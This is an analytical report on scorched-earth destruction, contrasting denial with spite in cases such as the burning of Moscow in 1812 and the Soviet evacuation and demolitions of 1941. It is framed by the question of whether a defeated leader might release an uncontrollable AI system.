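# Denial and vindictive destruction in scorched-earth campaigns, and what they imply for the release of uncontrollable AI

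## What do denial and vindictive destruction mean?

Scorched earth is the deliberate destruction of anything an enemy could use, by an army or government in territory that it holds or is leaving. Retreating forces have burned crops and cities, blown up bridges, flooded farmland and wrecked factories. Some did so to slow an enemy they still hoped to beat. Others kept destroying things after the war was lost and destruction could no longer help them, possibly because they wanted to hurt somebody. A newer worry is that the leader of a losing side might release an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody can control. Whether a leader would do that depends a good deal on what the leader wants from destruction.

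The practice is ancient, but the English name dates only from 1937. The dictionary entry *scorched earth policy*, on Encyclopedia.com, traces it to a report on the war between China and Japan and takes it to be a translation of the Chinese *jiaotu*. Time's *Scorched Earth Policy* (1937) is an early use, from the week in December when Nanking (now Nanjing), the abandoned Chinese capital, fell. The Chinese were burning down whole cities, including Chinkiang, 40 miles to the east, and destroying millions of dollars' worth of their own property. Their announced purpose was to make conquest as difficult as possible for Japan. T. V. Soong, a banker and the brother-in-law of the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, predicted that if China could hold out, Japan would be close to bankruptcy and revolution within three months. He was badly wrong about the timing, but the reasoning behind the policy is clear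 enough. China had lost its capital but not yet the war, and destroying what the Japanese army could have used made the war more expensive for Japan.

Denial means destroying or removing a resource so that the enemy cannot use it in a war whose outcome is still open. Vindictive destruction is wanted for the harm it does, to an enemy or to one's own people, and not for any effect on the outcome. It is driven by spite, which here means a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone, without expecting any gain.

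The same act of destruction can fit both descriptions. *Only an Ash Heap*, a cable of 7 December 1937 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that Nanking's defenders were blowing up buildings, ammunition dumps and hangars before they withdrew, to leave the conquerors nothing but an ash heap to occupy. An ammunition dump is an obvious thing to deny to an advancing army. Destroying the buildings might also be denial, since troops need shelter in December, or it might simply be defiance.

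Historians often use "scorched earth" more broadly than this. *Scorched Earth* (Mohr, 2023), a review of Emmanuel Kreike's book of the same name, describes four centuries in which armies lived off the land they took, stripped it to deprive their enemies, and ruined it to force the inhabitants into submission. Advancing conquerors did much of this. The cases relevant to a defeated leader involve retreating armies and governments close to collapse.

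### Denial in coercion theory

Strategists use the similar-sounding terms denial and punishment for a different distinction. From 1959, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder used them for two ways of deterring an attack. As Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, deterrence by denial relies on the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, while deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Snyder conceded that the distinction was not absolutely sharp. Both work by influencing an enemy's intentions.

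Robert Pape, another political scientist, applied the same distinction between denial and punishment to bombing. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape describes denial as reducing the enemy's chance of getting what is in dispute, usually territory. Punishment means attacking or threatening civilians and the civilian economy. Across 40 air campaigns, Pape found that denial was the most common reason governments conceded and that punishment rarely if ever worked. Whether using denial or punishment, the bomber wants the other government to give in.

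Vindictive destruction has no such aim. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), argued that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, so its only purpose, "unless sport or revenge", must be to influence somebody's behavior. For that to work, the victim has to see the violence coming and be able to avoid it by giving way. Coercion theory deals with violence meant to influence behavior, while vindictive destruction belongs to Schelling's exception. Pape's finding that punishing a government by bombing its civilians seldom changes its mind therefore has little bearing on vindictive destruction, because a leader who wants revenge need not care whether the government gives way.

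Denial by scorched earth also differs from denial in Pape's sense, though less so. A demolished bridge delays a column of trucks whether or not its commander is discouraged. Schelling called this brute force, and remarked that it works against weeds or floods as well as against armies. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) has the closest definition in the recent literature. It separates denial from deterrence altogether and defines it as a strategy aimed at frustrating the adversary's military power. It counts raids on an enemy's resources, such as the English raids through France in the Hundred Years War, as one form of denial.

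A losing side may also destroy things to deter third parties from doing what the victor, or the victim, did. This belongs with coercion because whoever orders the destruction expects to gain something from it, even though it may look like pure vengeance to the people who suffer it.

### Motive, effect and justification

In November 1938, officials in the Chinese city of Changsha set it on fire after hearing that Japanese troops were outside the walls. According to Time's *Scorched Flesh*, the Japanese were still 58 miles away. The officials had neglected to warn the inhabitants in time, and some 2,000 people burned to death. The motive was denial, but the fire denied the Japanese very little, because Chinese forces held the ruined city until 1944. The effect of the fire is therefore a poor guide to its motive.

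A commander's justification is the reason they give to superiors, the public or a court, which may be the real one or a cover. Commanders often cite military necessity, the legal standard that permits some destruction of property when fighting the war requires it. When the Holy Roman Emperor's troops retreated from the Swedes through Pomerania in 1630, they devastated the country and said they were cutting off Swedish supplies. By the traditional account, their general, Torquato Conti, was taking revenge on the Duke of Pomerania.

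Schelling thought that coercion and brute force differ as often in intent as in instrument, and that the motives themselves can be "mixed and confused". The same is true of denial and revenge, which is why the burning of Moscow in 1812 and Hitler's demolition order of March 1945 are hard to classify.

In this report, a leader is "defeated" when their side can no longer avoid losing, whether or not the leader believes it. Soong expected to win even after the capital was lost, and China did end the war on the winning side. But leaders act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. One whose armies are finished may expect rescue until the last day, and destroy things for what seem like sound military reasons. Another may despair too early and turn to revenge while their side could still avoid losing.

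### A rule for comparing the motives

A simple inequality helps to keep all this apart. It is this reference's own simplification, an aid to comparison rather than a finding about how leaders think. A leader destroys something when

Δp·V + s·h > c

Δp is the leader's estimate of the gain in the chance of avoiding defeat, and V is what avoiding defeat is worth to the leader. Together they make up the motive for denial. h is the harm to those the leader wants to hurt, and s is the weight the leader puts on that harm, so s·h is the motive of spite. c is the loss to the leader's own side, as the leader counts it, and it weighs against both motives.

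Suppose a leader thinks that wrecking a port would raise the chance of avoiding defeat by five percentage points, so Δp is 0.05. Let the value of avoiding defeat, V, be 1,000 and the downside of wrecking the port, c, be 30, in the same units. Denial alone is then worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 30, so the leader wrecks the port even without ill will toward anyone.

If the war is lost and the leader knows it, Δp is zero and the first term vanishes. Suppose wrecking the port would do 100 units of harm to people the leader hates. Wrecking it is then worthwhile to the leader only if s times 100 exceeds 30, so s must be above 0.3. Such a leader would give up 30 units of the home side's welfare to inflict 100 units of harm, which is a strong taste for revenge.

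But c is the loss *as the leader counts it*. If the leader stops caring about the population, perhaps believing that the people have failed and deserve what is coming, the leader might put the loss of the port at 5 instead of 30, even though the port matters as much as ever to those who live from it. Then s need only exceed 0.05, so a mild grudge is enough, even though the leader's hatred has not grown.

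The motives can also add up. The rule can be rearranged as s > (c − Δp·V)/h. If c is again 30 and Δp is only 0.02, denial is worth 20, which is 10 less than c, and any s above 0.1 makes up the difference. This leader could cite a military reason in good faith but would have left the port standing without the spite.

A despatch in FEPOW Family's *The Scorched Earth Policy* shows British commanders in Malaya making roughly this kind of comparison, item by item, in December 1941. They already had a limited "denial scheme" covering bridges, repair workshops, vehicles and boats when instructions arrived to apply an unrestricted scorched earth policy throughout the country. The commanders saw no difficulty in destroying bridges, which they had been demolishing since the fighting began, or rubber stocks and British-owned machinery. They did see difficulties in destroying food, water and hospital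 power supplies, because Britain had promised the inhabitants protection by treaty and people deprived of necessities might listen to Japanese propaganda. They also feared that explosions behind the lines would dishearten their own troops, give away the coming retreat and push civilians toward helping the stronger side. In the terms of the rule, destroying the waterworks had a high c, and its Δp might have been negative. After consulting London, the War Council ordered a scorched earth policy that spared water supplies, power plants and food already distributed to civilians.

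Two things fit the rule badly. A warning to others would need a separate term for the value of deterring them. And V is how much the leader values avoiding defeat, which may be far more than the country does if the leader expects prison or execution afterwards.

### Gambling for resurrection

That gap between leader and country is the basis of a third explanation for what losing leaders do, the gamble for resurrection. This is a very risky act by a losing leader who hopes to reverse the defeat. Downs and Rocke (1994) introduced the idea to the study of war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens usually know much less than their leader about a foreign war, so they have to judge the leader by its outcome, not by whether it was a sensible bet at the start. Removing leaders who do badly discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason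 to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because stopping means losing office.

Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), argued that regimes between democracy and dictatorship are the most prone to gamble on continuing a losing war. Their leaders are likely to face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as after a disastrous one, so they have little to lose by fighting on. Prorok (2013) similarly argued that in civil wars, the leaders with the most reason to gamble are those whom their followers and opponents hold responsible for the war.

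The incentive does not depend on anybody being misinformed. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, built a model in which everyone knows how the war is going. Its outcome is a number x between 0 (worst for the leader's country) and 1 (best). In the simplest version each of n people whose backing counts supports the leader with probability x, and the leader needs more than half of them. The leader's chance of keeping office is then approximately

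Φ[√n(x − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. Take 200 supporters and a war heading for an outcome of 0.4. The leader's chance of survival is about 8 percent. Now let the leader gamble, with even odds of ending at 0.2 or at 0.6. The average outcome for the country is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about 46 percent. For a leader who is comfortably ahead the curve bends the other way, and the same leader would prefer certainty. Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917, which German leaders launched knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

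In the rule above, a gamble appeals to a leader because of Δp·V, as denial does, but its results vary more. A demolished bridge usually gains a little time, while a failed gamble can turn a bad peace into a catastrophe. Unlike vindictive destruction, a gamble makes sense only if the leader thinks the outcome might still change.

### Uncontrollable AI and release

An uncontrollable AI is a system that its operators cannot reliably direct, restrain or shut down. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that writers on "loss of control" often mean something similar, a failure to constrain what the system does. The paper instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The two kinds of control usually go together, since people who cannot direct a powerful system will have trouble getting what they want. A vindictive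 leader who wants only ruin might be an exception, because a system that no one can direct could conceivably bring it about, although it might also do something else entirely.

Release means letting an AI system run beyond anyone's control. Leaking a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, is a different act, because whoever has the file and enough computers could run the model under close supervision. Using an AI as a weapon under human command is not release either, however destructive the weapon.

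For AI, the question is which of denial, spite, or the hope of a last-minute reversal, if any, would lead a defeated leader to release a system that nobody can control. No defeated leader has yet had such a system, so the evidence has to come from what losing sides did with the things they had.

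## Was Moscow burned in 1812 to deny it to Napoleon?

Fire destroyed most of Moscow in September 1812, but nobody has found an order to burn the city. The governor who supposedly gave the order later denied it, and the occupying French army found enough food in what was left to stay for a month. The fire is still the standard example of scorched earth. The usual account, which is partly true, is that the Russians burned their old capital so that the French emperor Napoleon could not spend the winter there, and that his army perished on the way home.

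### An army that had outrun its supplies

Napoleon crossed the river Neman into Russia on 24 June 1812 with about half a million men. Boats could bring flour, brandy and biscuit as far as Vilna (now Vilnius), and Napoleon expected the horses to eat whatever was ripening in the fields. Beyond Vilna the roads turned to mud. Horses died for lack of fodder, which left fewer to pull the supply wagons. The wagons had to travel faster than the army to catch up with it. Hungry soldiers went out foraging, which made it easier to desert.

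The retreating Russians made foraging harder. The French army reported in four bulletins between 30 June and 23 July that the Russians had burned their own stores before leaving. By late August the Russians were also burning bridges and breaking up roads. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz later explained that the retreating army has the advantage on this kind of march because it eats what lies along the road and destroys the rest, while its pursuer has to bring everything up from behind. This was a clear case of denial, and the Soviet government used the same method in 1941.

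Denial worked only because Russia still had an army to take advantage of French hunger. At Borodino, west of Moscow, the Russians lost nearly half their troops on 7 September, according to Russian Life's *Moscow's Last Great Fire* (2012). *The Burning of Moscow*, by the Soviet historian Tarle (1942), quotes an aide who recalled that 45,000 men were left to hold a position that 96,000 had held before, while Napoleon's Guard had not yet fought. On 13 September the Russian commander-in-chief, Mikhail Kutuzov, told a council of generals in the village of Fili that there was hope of winning the war as long as the army existed, but that if the army was lost, Moscow and Russia would be lost too. In another account of the meeting, he called Moscow a sponge that would suck Napoleon in.

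Neither remark is a call to burn Moscow. Kutuzov was arguing for giving up the city to save the army, and the sponge image, if anything, suggests that the French would want to stay there.

### The fire, 14 to 18 September

The Russian army marched through Moscow on 14 September and left to the southeast, and crowds of inhabitants followed. Of some 270,000 people, perhaps 6,200 to 10,000 civilians remained, along with 10,000 to 15,000 sick and wounded Russian soldiers. The rearguard's commander persuaded the French cavalry to wait four hours by warning that the inhabitants would otherwise fight. Tarle notes that the delay allowed thousands more people to escape but did not save the arsenal, with its new rifles, or the depots of grain and cloth.

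Much of the following account comes from the memoirs of Armand de Caulaincourt, a French general and former ambassador to Russia who was travelling with Napoleon. Around 11 that night, the French command heard that the shopping arcade was on fire. The officers sent to deal with it had no equipment and could find no pumps. Two small fires broke out in distant parts of the city, and the French blamed careless soldiers.

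Napoleon moved into the Kremlin on 15 September. At 8 p.m. the French dismissed another fire as a campfire that had got out of hand. At 10:30 Caulaincourt's servant woke him to say that the city had been burning for three-quarters of an hour. The glow was bright enough to read by. A strong north wind drove two fires toward the center, and two more appeared shortly after midnight. By 4 a.m. on 16 September the fire had spread throughout the city, and the officers finally woke Napoleon.

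The wind then turned a little to the west and carried embers more than 200 meters. Guardsmen put out a fire in the Kremlin arsenal, and people stood on the kitchen roof with brooms and buckets to brush off the sparks. At about 4 p.m. Napoleon left for the Petrovsky Palace, northwest of the city. The fire burned through 17 September and died down on the evening of the 18th, when the wind dropped and it began to rain. Napoleon returned to the Kremlin that day.

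By one count, the fire destroyed 6,496 of Moscow's 9,151 houses, or 71 percent, and 122 of its 329 churches. Military Wiki adds 8,251 shops and warehouses to the losses. Of the 9,151 houses, 6,584 were wooden and 2,567 were brick. Some accounts misreport those two numbers as the losses, which would mean that every house was destroyed.

In a 1990 book on the campaign, the historian Richard Riehn put the losses much higher, with only about 200 of 4,000 stone buildings and 500 of 8,000 wooden houses still standing. That would be a loss of 94 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the usual estimate of three-quarters or with the French army's staying another month. Riehn's starting total of some 1,600 churches also looks more like the proverbial "forty times forty" churches of Moscow than a count. The lower estimates of the damage are safer, although it is not obvious what counts as destroyed.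 Rustam Rakhmatullin of the preservation group Arkhnadzor told Russian Life that most stone and brick buildings kept their walls and lost only their roofs and other wooden parts.

### Who set the fires?

Suspicion has always centered on Count Fyodor Rostopchin, who had become governor-general of Moscow that May. Gateway to Russia's *Who burned down Moscow in 1812?* attributes the departure of the fire brigades to his orders. The French found that the Russians had also taken away some of the city's fire pumps and disabled the rest, which is the strongest evidence against an accident. The disabled pumps are better evidence than the removed ones, which an official might have evacuated only because they were valuable.

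Caulaincourt also reported finding fuses in public and private buildings, and even in the sleeping quarters of the Kremlin. Another officer in Napoleon's army, Baron Dedem, heard a powder magazine blow up near the Kaluga Gate, followed by several rockets, and then fires appeared in several neighborhoods. The French also caught people setting fires, and the officer Cesare De Laugier listed police agents, disguised Cossacks, convicts, officials and seminarians among them. Many prisoners said they were acting on Rostopchin's orders.

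The confessions are somewhat suspect. The French were executing arsonists on the spot, and frightened prisoners may say whatever their captors want to hear. Napoleon also needed somebody to blame. Zemtsov (2016), in *Moscow under Napoleon*, describes Napoleon trying, around 20 September, to clear himself and the army of the charge of destroying the city, and a trial of alleged arsonists followed on the 24th.

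Private letters are better evidence, since a soldier writing home had less reason to build a case. Zemtsov's 2014 book on the occupation collects many of them, along with the testimony of Moscow residents. Sokolov argues in *The French in Moscow* (2016), a review of the book, that these sources should remove any remaining doubt that the fire was arson, and he names four other Russian historians who held the same view. At least one of them, Nikolai Troitsky, thought that both Rostopchin and Kutuzov had ordered it. The letters are strong evidence of Russian arson but much weaker evidence that Russian leaders ordered it, because a French soldier who saw a man with a torch could not easily know who had sent him.

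No written order to burn the city survives, nor any report from somebody who carried one out. This is not very surprising, since few officials would want to sign an order to burn a city with thousands of their own wounded in it. Gateway to Russia adds that Rostopchin would have needed authority from Kutuzov or the tsar, and that the police had no time for sabotage because Kutuzov had asked for as many of them as possible to guide the army through the streets. But a few policemen would have been enough to start a fire. When peasants pointed out the glow of the burning city to Kutuzov, he said that it was a pity and promised to smash Napoleon's head. He does not sound as if he had planned the fire, though he may have been careful about what he said in front of peasants.

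Rostopchin's own statements are close to worthless as evidence because they contradict each other. He told the diplomat Semyon Vorontsov that Napoleon had burned Moscow as a pretext for plundering it. In 1823, while living in Paris, he published a pamphlet, *La vérité sur l'incendie de Moscou* (The Truth about the Fire of Moscow), denying responsibility. At other times he celebrated his part in the fire. He also burned Voronovo, his estate outside the city, rather than leave it to the French. That makes it easier to believe that he ordered the burning of Moscow, but a landowner can burn an estate without killing anyone, and Rostopchin knew that Moscow was full of wounded men.

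The best-known argument against blaming arson for the fire comes from a novel, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (1869). Tolstoy compared the deserted city to a heap of wood shavings on which sparks fall for days. Fires had broken out in Moscow almost daily, he wrote, even when the owners were at home and the police were on duty. Once the owners had gone and foreign soldiers were smoking pipes, cooking twice a day and making campfires out of government chairs, he argued, the city was bound to burn, with or without arson. He thought Vienna and Berlin had survived French occupation because their inhabitants stayed.

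This is persuasive as an account of how easily Moscow could burn. The historian Alexander Mikaberidze, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *To Strike Fear Into Napoleon’s Occupying Army, These Retreating Soldiers Burned Down Their Own City*, describes French officers and men eagerly settling into the mansions of rich Muscovites. Thousands of tired men in strange houses were likely to start many fires. Looters carrying torches could also have started fires, and Martin (2001), in *Die Napoleonische Okkupation Moskaus 1812*, points out that poor Russians as well as foreign soldiers looted the city, which Russian historians seldom mention.

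Tolstoy's argument, however, does not account for the fuses or the broken pumps. He dismissed the pumps as inferior, but a city where fires start every day needs some way to put them out. He also doubted that there was any arson, because he thought nobody had a reason to burn the houses. Yet earlier in the same part of the novel, he wrote that in town after town from Smolensk onward, the poor had stayed behind and burned what was left.

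A much weaker argument on the other side appears in Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1860 entry *Rostopchin*, which bases the case for Rostopchin's guilt on the presumption that the flames were too well timed and too successful not to be the work of one designing mind. This infers intention from the result, and the fire at Changsha shows how badly such an inference can go wrong. It also assumes that the fire was a success.

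*The Burning of Moscow* (Mikaberidze, 2014) devotes a chapter, "By Accident or Malice?", to who burned the city, but accident and malice are not mutually exclusive. On the evidence here, Rostopchin almost certainly ordered the burning of food stores and the removal of the pumps, and Russians set at least some of the other fires. French carelessness, looting and a gale could have caused the rest of the destruction. Rostopchin may also have ordered the destruction of the whole city, which is likely enough to take seriously but remains unproven.

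### Did the fire deny Napoleon anything?

The fire did not deny Napoleon shelter. If 6,496 of Moscow's 9,151 houses burned, 2,655 were left. Zemtsov calculated from French military archives that Napoleon had more than 115,000 fit soldiers in Moscow in early October, so housing them all without using churches or barracks would have meant about 43 men per surviving house. That is crowded, but part of the army was camping on the outskirts anyway. The French general Marcellin Marbot thought enough buildings remained to house the entire army for a month, and disputed that the fire was the main cause of the campaign's failure.

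The fire did not destroy all the food either. The French quickly put out most of the fires in the food stores that Rostopchin had ordered burned. Soldiers then found warehouses along the waterways full of grain, flour and hay. Dedem believed that with proper discipline the army could have lived comfortably in Moscow for another three months. He may have been too optimistic, or may have preferred to blame indiscipline for the disaster that followed. By 2 October, wounded French soldiers in the Foundling Home, a large orphanage used partly as a French hospital, were taking cabbage and potatoes from Russians, according to a police report cited by Zemtsov. At least some people were short of food, but the army would not have had 115,000 fit men after starving for three weeks.

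Horses were the more serious problem. In early October Napoleon gave up a plan to march on St Petersburg, partly because forage had run out and the horses were dying. On 7 October, in mild weather, no courier from Moscow reached Vilna because there were not enough horses. The next day Murat, who commanded the cavalry, personally asked a Russian general to let the French go foraging. The fire must have burned some hay, but Cossacks and armed peasants around the city kept the French from getting more by killing anyone who strayed. On 28 September a foraging party loaded 26 wagons with food at an estate west of Moscow and lost 15 of them to Cossacks on the way back. The French also wasted horses they could not replace. The police reports include complaints that soldiers were shooting them for fun.

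Sokolov thinks the fire ruined the army in another way, by destroying its discipline. In his view Borodino had not fatally weakened the army, because reinforcements had brought it nearly back to its former strength, but the fire set off a scramble for loot from which it never recovered. The looting is well documented, and on 9 October a police official was still reporting a gang of robbers that only a considerable force could disperse. It is less clear how much of the looting the fire caused. Napoleon permitted looting for a time, and Tolstoy thought the army fell apart as soon as its men scattered among rich and empty houses. If he was right, the evacuation alone would have been enough to ruin it.

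The fire may have hurt Napoleon more by making it harder to negotiate peace, which was his aim in coming to Moscow. He told Ivan Tutolmin, the head of the Foundling Home, that he would have treated the city as he had treated Vienna and Berlin if the Russians had not abandoned and burned it. On 20 September he wrote to Tsar Alexander, who did not answer. On 5 October he sent an envoy to Kutuzov, with no more success. Jourquin (2022) links the fire to the loss of the political outcome Napoleon wanted. This is plausible, since he could have offered to return an undamaged Moscow in exchange for a treaty, and a ruined city was worth much less. But Alexander might have refused to negotiate in either case.

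On 15 October Napoleon ordered the evacuation of 12,000 sick and wounded. Three days later the Russians surprised Murat's camp at Winkovo, and on the 19th Napoleon marched out with about 108,000 men, leaving Marshal Mortier behind with orders to blow up the Kremlin. He was short of horses, the first snow had fallen, winter was near and no peace was in sight. The fire had been out for a month, so it is hard to argue that it drove him away.

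The fire may have helped the Russians partly because it failed to deny Moscow to Napoleon. Kutuzov was bringing in food and recruits through Kaluga, to the south, and was happy for Napoleon to stay as long as possible. If the fire had made Moscow uninhabitable, the French might have left in September, with a month of decent weather ahead of them.

Stripping the countryside did the French much more damage. Napoleon first tried to retreat through unspoiled country to the southwest. After a battle at Maloyaroslavets on 24 October, he turned back to the road he had come by, where both armies had already eaten or burned nearly everything. Fewer than 100,000 men were left when the French crossed the border in December, and cold and disease had killed more men than the Russians had.

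### Denial and hatred in Rostopchin's motives

Rostopchin had disliked French influence for years. Under Tsar Paul he opposed an alliance with France, and after losing his post in 1801 he spent a decade on his estate writing satires about Russians who admired the French. As governor he expelled French residents from Moscow. Germaine de Staël, a French writer who visited him in the summer of 1812, later wrote that he had his own mansions burned so that no Frenchman could stay in them. If this is true, it was an expensive gesture with very little military value. But he moved to Paris in 1817 and kept a salon there, which would be strange if he hated the French as people.

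Before the fire, Rostopchin wrote mostly about denial. In August he told Prince Pyotr Bagration, one of the Russian army commanders, that if Napoleon came, the people would turn Moscow to ashes, and he would find charcoal instead of riches and warehouses of bread. Rostopchin thought Napoleon should be told this in advance. That is close to what Snyder would later call deterrence by denial, because an enemy who expects to find nothing has less reason to come. Rostopchin did not dwell in the letter on making the French suffer.

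Rostopchin's order to burn the food stores is more ambiguous. He wanted them burned in sight of the enemy where feasible. Burning the grain out of sight would have denied it to the French just as well, and burning it in front of them gave them a chance to put the fires out, which they mostly did. His wish to show defiance seems to have made the denial less effective. But he may also have meant to discourage the French, and he had little time to act earlier, because Kutuzov kept promising a battle for Moscow until the day before the army left.

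Hatred may have made it easier for Rostopchin to accept the losses, including the deaths of some 2,000 wounded Russians in the fire, but everything he clearly ordered can be explained without it. With the Russian army intact and Napoleon far from his supplies, destroying the stores had a reasonable chance of helping to win the war, and a governor who felt no hatred might have done the same. Moscow is therefore good evidence of how much a government will sacrifice while it still expects to win. It offers very little evidence about leaders who have stopped expecting to win, because the Russians never reached that point.

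## How did the Soviet retreat of 1941 deny resources, and what did denial cost civilians?

The Soviet Union came much closer to defeat in 1941 than Russia had in 1812. Germany invaded on 22 June, and by mid-autumn its armies had taken Kiev, besieged Leningrad and begun to threaten Moscow. The economic historian Mark Harrison recounted in *Barbarossa* (1992) that the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, lost his nerve after a week and retreated to a country house. When senior colleagues came to propose a war cabinet, he seems to have thought they had come to arrest him. In October he tried to make peace by offering Hitler the Baltic states, Belorussia, Moldavia and part of Ukraine. Throughout these months the Soviet government kept removing or destroying whatever the Germans might use. It had good military reasons for this, but Soviet civilians suffered greatly as a result.

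### Moving what could be moved

Stalin announced the policy on 3 July in a radio address, *Stalin: Brothers and Sisters!* (1941). Wherever the Red Army had to retreat, it was to leave the enemy no engines, railway cars, grain or fuel. Farmers were to drive off their cattle and hand their grain to the state, which would ship it to the rear. People were to destroy "without fail" anything valuable they could not take away. Behind the German lines, guerrillas were to blow up bridges and burn stores. Stalin reminded his listeners that Napoleon's army had also seemed invincible, and told them that the Soviet Union was bound to win and would have allies.

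This order of preference makes sense as denial. Moving a lathe to the Urals keeps it from the Germans as well as blowing it up does, and the Soviet army still gets the shells. In the rule given earlier, moving the lathe has a higher Δp and a lower c. Installations too big to move could be disabled rather than destroyed, an option Stalin did not mention in the broadcast. According to JMHUM's *the Dnipro Hydroelectric Power Plant was blown up by Soviet troops*, from a Ukrainian museum, retreating forces had to disable the main facilities they could not take. An invader cannot use a power station without its essential parts, but its owners can repair it after liberation more easily than they can rebuild a ruin. Complete destruction was the most expensive option and the last resort.

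Moving things takes time, however, and the government had made no plans to do it. Military doctrine held that the Red Army would stop any invader at the border, and by the late 1930s suggesting otherwise had become treasonous. Most specialized arms factories stood in the exposed south and west because it was cheaper to expand production where it already existed. Edwards's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* adds that Stalin feared planning for evacuation would encourage defeatism.

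The government therefore improvised, setting up an Evacuation Council within days of the invasion. Nikolai Shvernik was chairing it by October. As *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* describes, the council sent directives about individual factories, and from July whole plants, or at least their most important machines, began to leave the Baltic republics, Ukraine and western Russia. Harrison calls the evacuation an act of inspired improvisation, and notes that many people, especially on farms, started moving things without waiting for Moscow's instructions.

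Edwards counts 1,523 large defense enterprises evacuated, while other estimates range from about 1,500 to 2,500 enterprises. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a count of large defense plants will be lower than one that includes small workshops. A factory that sent its best machines east and abandoned the rest could also be counted as either moved or lost. The total also depends on the dates covered, because a second wave of evacuation followed in the summer and fall of 1942. The records were also poor. In the second half of 1941, the railways carried an average of 165,000 carloads of industrial equipment east every month, while planners in Moscow were still issuing instructions to factories that existed only on paper.

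Estimates of how many people moved range from about 17 million to 25 million. Officials registered some, but many others simply fled. These totals combine factory workers, their families, and refugees who had nothing to do with industry. *The southern Urals* describes the original task as moving tens of thousands of industrial workers and millions of other civilians. The final number of workers must have been far higher, since even 100 from each of 1,523 plants would make about 150,000.

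Evacuation denied the machines to both sides for some months, because factories could not produce anything in transit. Aircraft production fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely more than 1,000 in the fourth, and production of the main tank models fell from 540 a month to 400. Harrison attributes the autumn shortfall in aircraft and tanks to the number of plants in transit. In a later chapter, *Industry and the Economy* (2008), Harrison counts the relocation among the heavy burdens of having built so many arms factories within Germany's reach. But the evacuated plants eventually restarted in the east. By 1944 Soviet industry was making 3,400 aircraft and nearly 1,800 armored vehicles a month, which it could hardly have done if the Soviets had left the machines in place or blown them up.

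Civilians suffered because the evacuation was rushed. The government gave priority to defense plants and their workers, who got larger rations, better housing and better medical care than other evacuees. Those others were mostly women, children and old people, who traveled in crowded cars with little food or water. Some then waited for weeks in railway stations. Many died of malnutrition and exposure, and disease among the evacuees contributed to epidemics that lasted for years. Other civilians had no chance to leave. Harrison describes Stalin as reluctant to let noncombatants leave Leningrad because he did not want to signal a retreat, and about a million people died there.

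### What the Germans got

*Grave Situation*, a newspaper report of October 1941, said that the captured industries would be of little immediate benefit to the Germans, while factories further east were still working for the Russians. The British press had every reason to hope this was true, but there is some evidence for it.

The coal mines of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, were among the most valuable things the Germans captured. Between the first and second halves of 1941, Soviet supplies of coal and electric power fell by a third, and supplies of iron and steel fell by as much as half. These figures don't measure how much the Germans gained, because the Soviet Union lost the same amount of coal whether a captured mine was flooded or working. German managers reopened some of the Donbas pits but never got production anywhere near the prewar level, partly because of the Soviet demolitions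 and partly because they were short of miners, food and transport.

On 18 August 1941, Soviet secret police disabled the machinery of the Dnieper power station at Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and blew a hole in its dam. The plant had briefly been the largest hydroelectric station in the world. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, the Germans had it running again by the following summer, so the demolition denied them its electricity for about a year. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, describes the repair as partial. In 1943 the Germans blew up the dam themselves to slow the Soviet advance. Full repairs took until about 1950, so local people went without a fully working power station for most of a decade.

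People in the occupied territories also lost whatever grain, cattle and fuel the Soviet authorities had taken away or burned. The number who died as a result is very hard to estimate. By Harrison's figures, more than 13 million people in these territories died prematurely, but he describes the land as devastated by looting, enslavement and extermination, which were German policies. If the Soviet authorities had left the food behind, the Germans might well have seized it.

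### The unfired charges under Moscow

On 15 October 1941, with the defensive line west of Moscow failing, Stalin signed a resolution to move the government and the foreign embassies out of the city. In the resolution, published in English as *Stalin's Order to Evacuate* (1941), he also put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), and the party official Aleksandr Shcherbakov in charge of demolitions. They were to blow up the factories, warehouses and institutions that could not be moved, along with the metro's electrical equipment, but only if enemy forces appeared at the gates of Moscow. They were to spare the water supply and the sewers.

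The next day Moscow panicked. The authorities shut and mined the metro, and people looted and fled, fearing that their leaders had deserted them. On 17 October, according to Russian Life (2021), the authorities announced that they would not surrender the city.

The NKVD prepared to destroy much more than factories. *Lubyanka in the Days of the Battle for Moscow* (Fischer, 2004), a review of declassified NKVD documents, lists charges in the Kremlin, two hotels, a cathedral, the foreign ministry and the orchestra pit of the Bolshoi Theater. The NKVD also mined the country houses of all the Soviet leaders except Stalin, who feared somebody might use the explosives against him. History News Network's *Stalin planned to destroy Moscow if the Nazis moved in* puts the number of mined buildings at more than 1,200. Fischer includes the water supply among the targets, which contradicts the resolution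 of 15 October. The NKVD may have exceeded its instructions, or Stalin may have changed them.

The NKVD also gave grenades to ballet dancers, musicians and circus acrobats, hoping they could get close enough to German officers to kill them after the city fell. A bomb in a theater or a hotel would have suited the same plan, which may explain why the Bolshoi's orchestra pit was on the list, although its loss seems unlikely to have hurt the German army. This is not denial in the strict sense, since the bomb was meant to kill Germans, but it was still an attempt to affect the war. Saint Basil's Cathedral, which was also on the list, is harder to explain.

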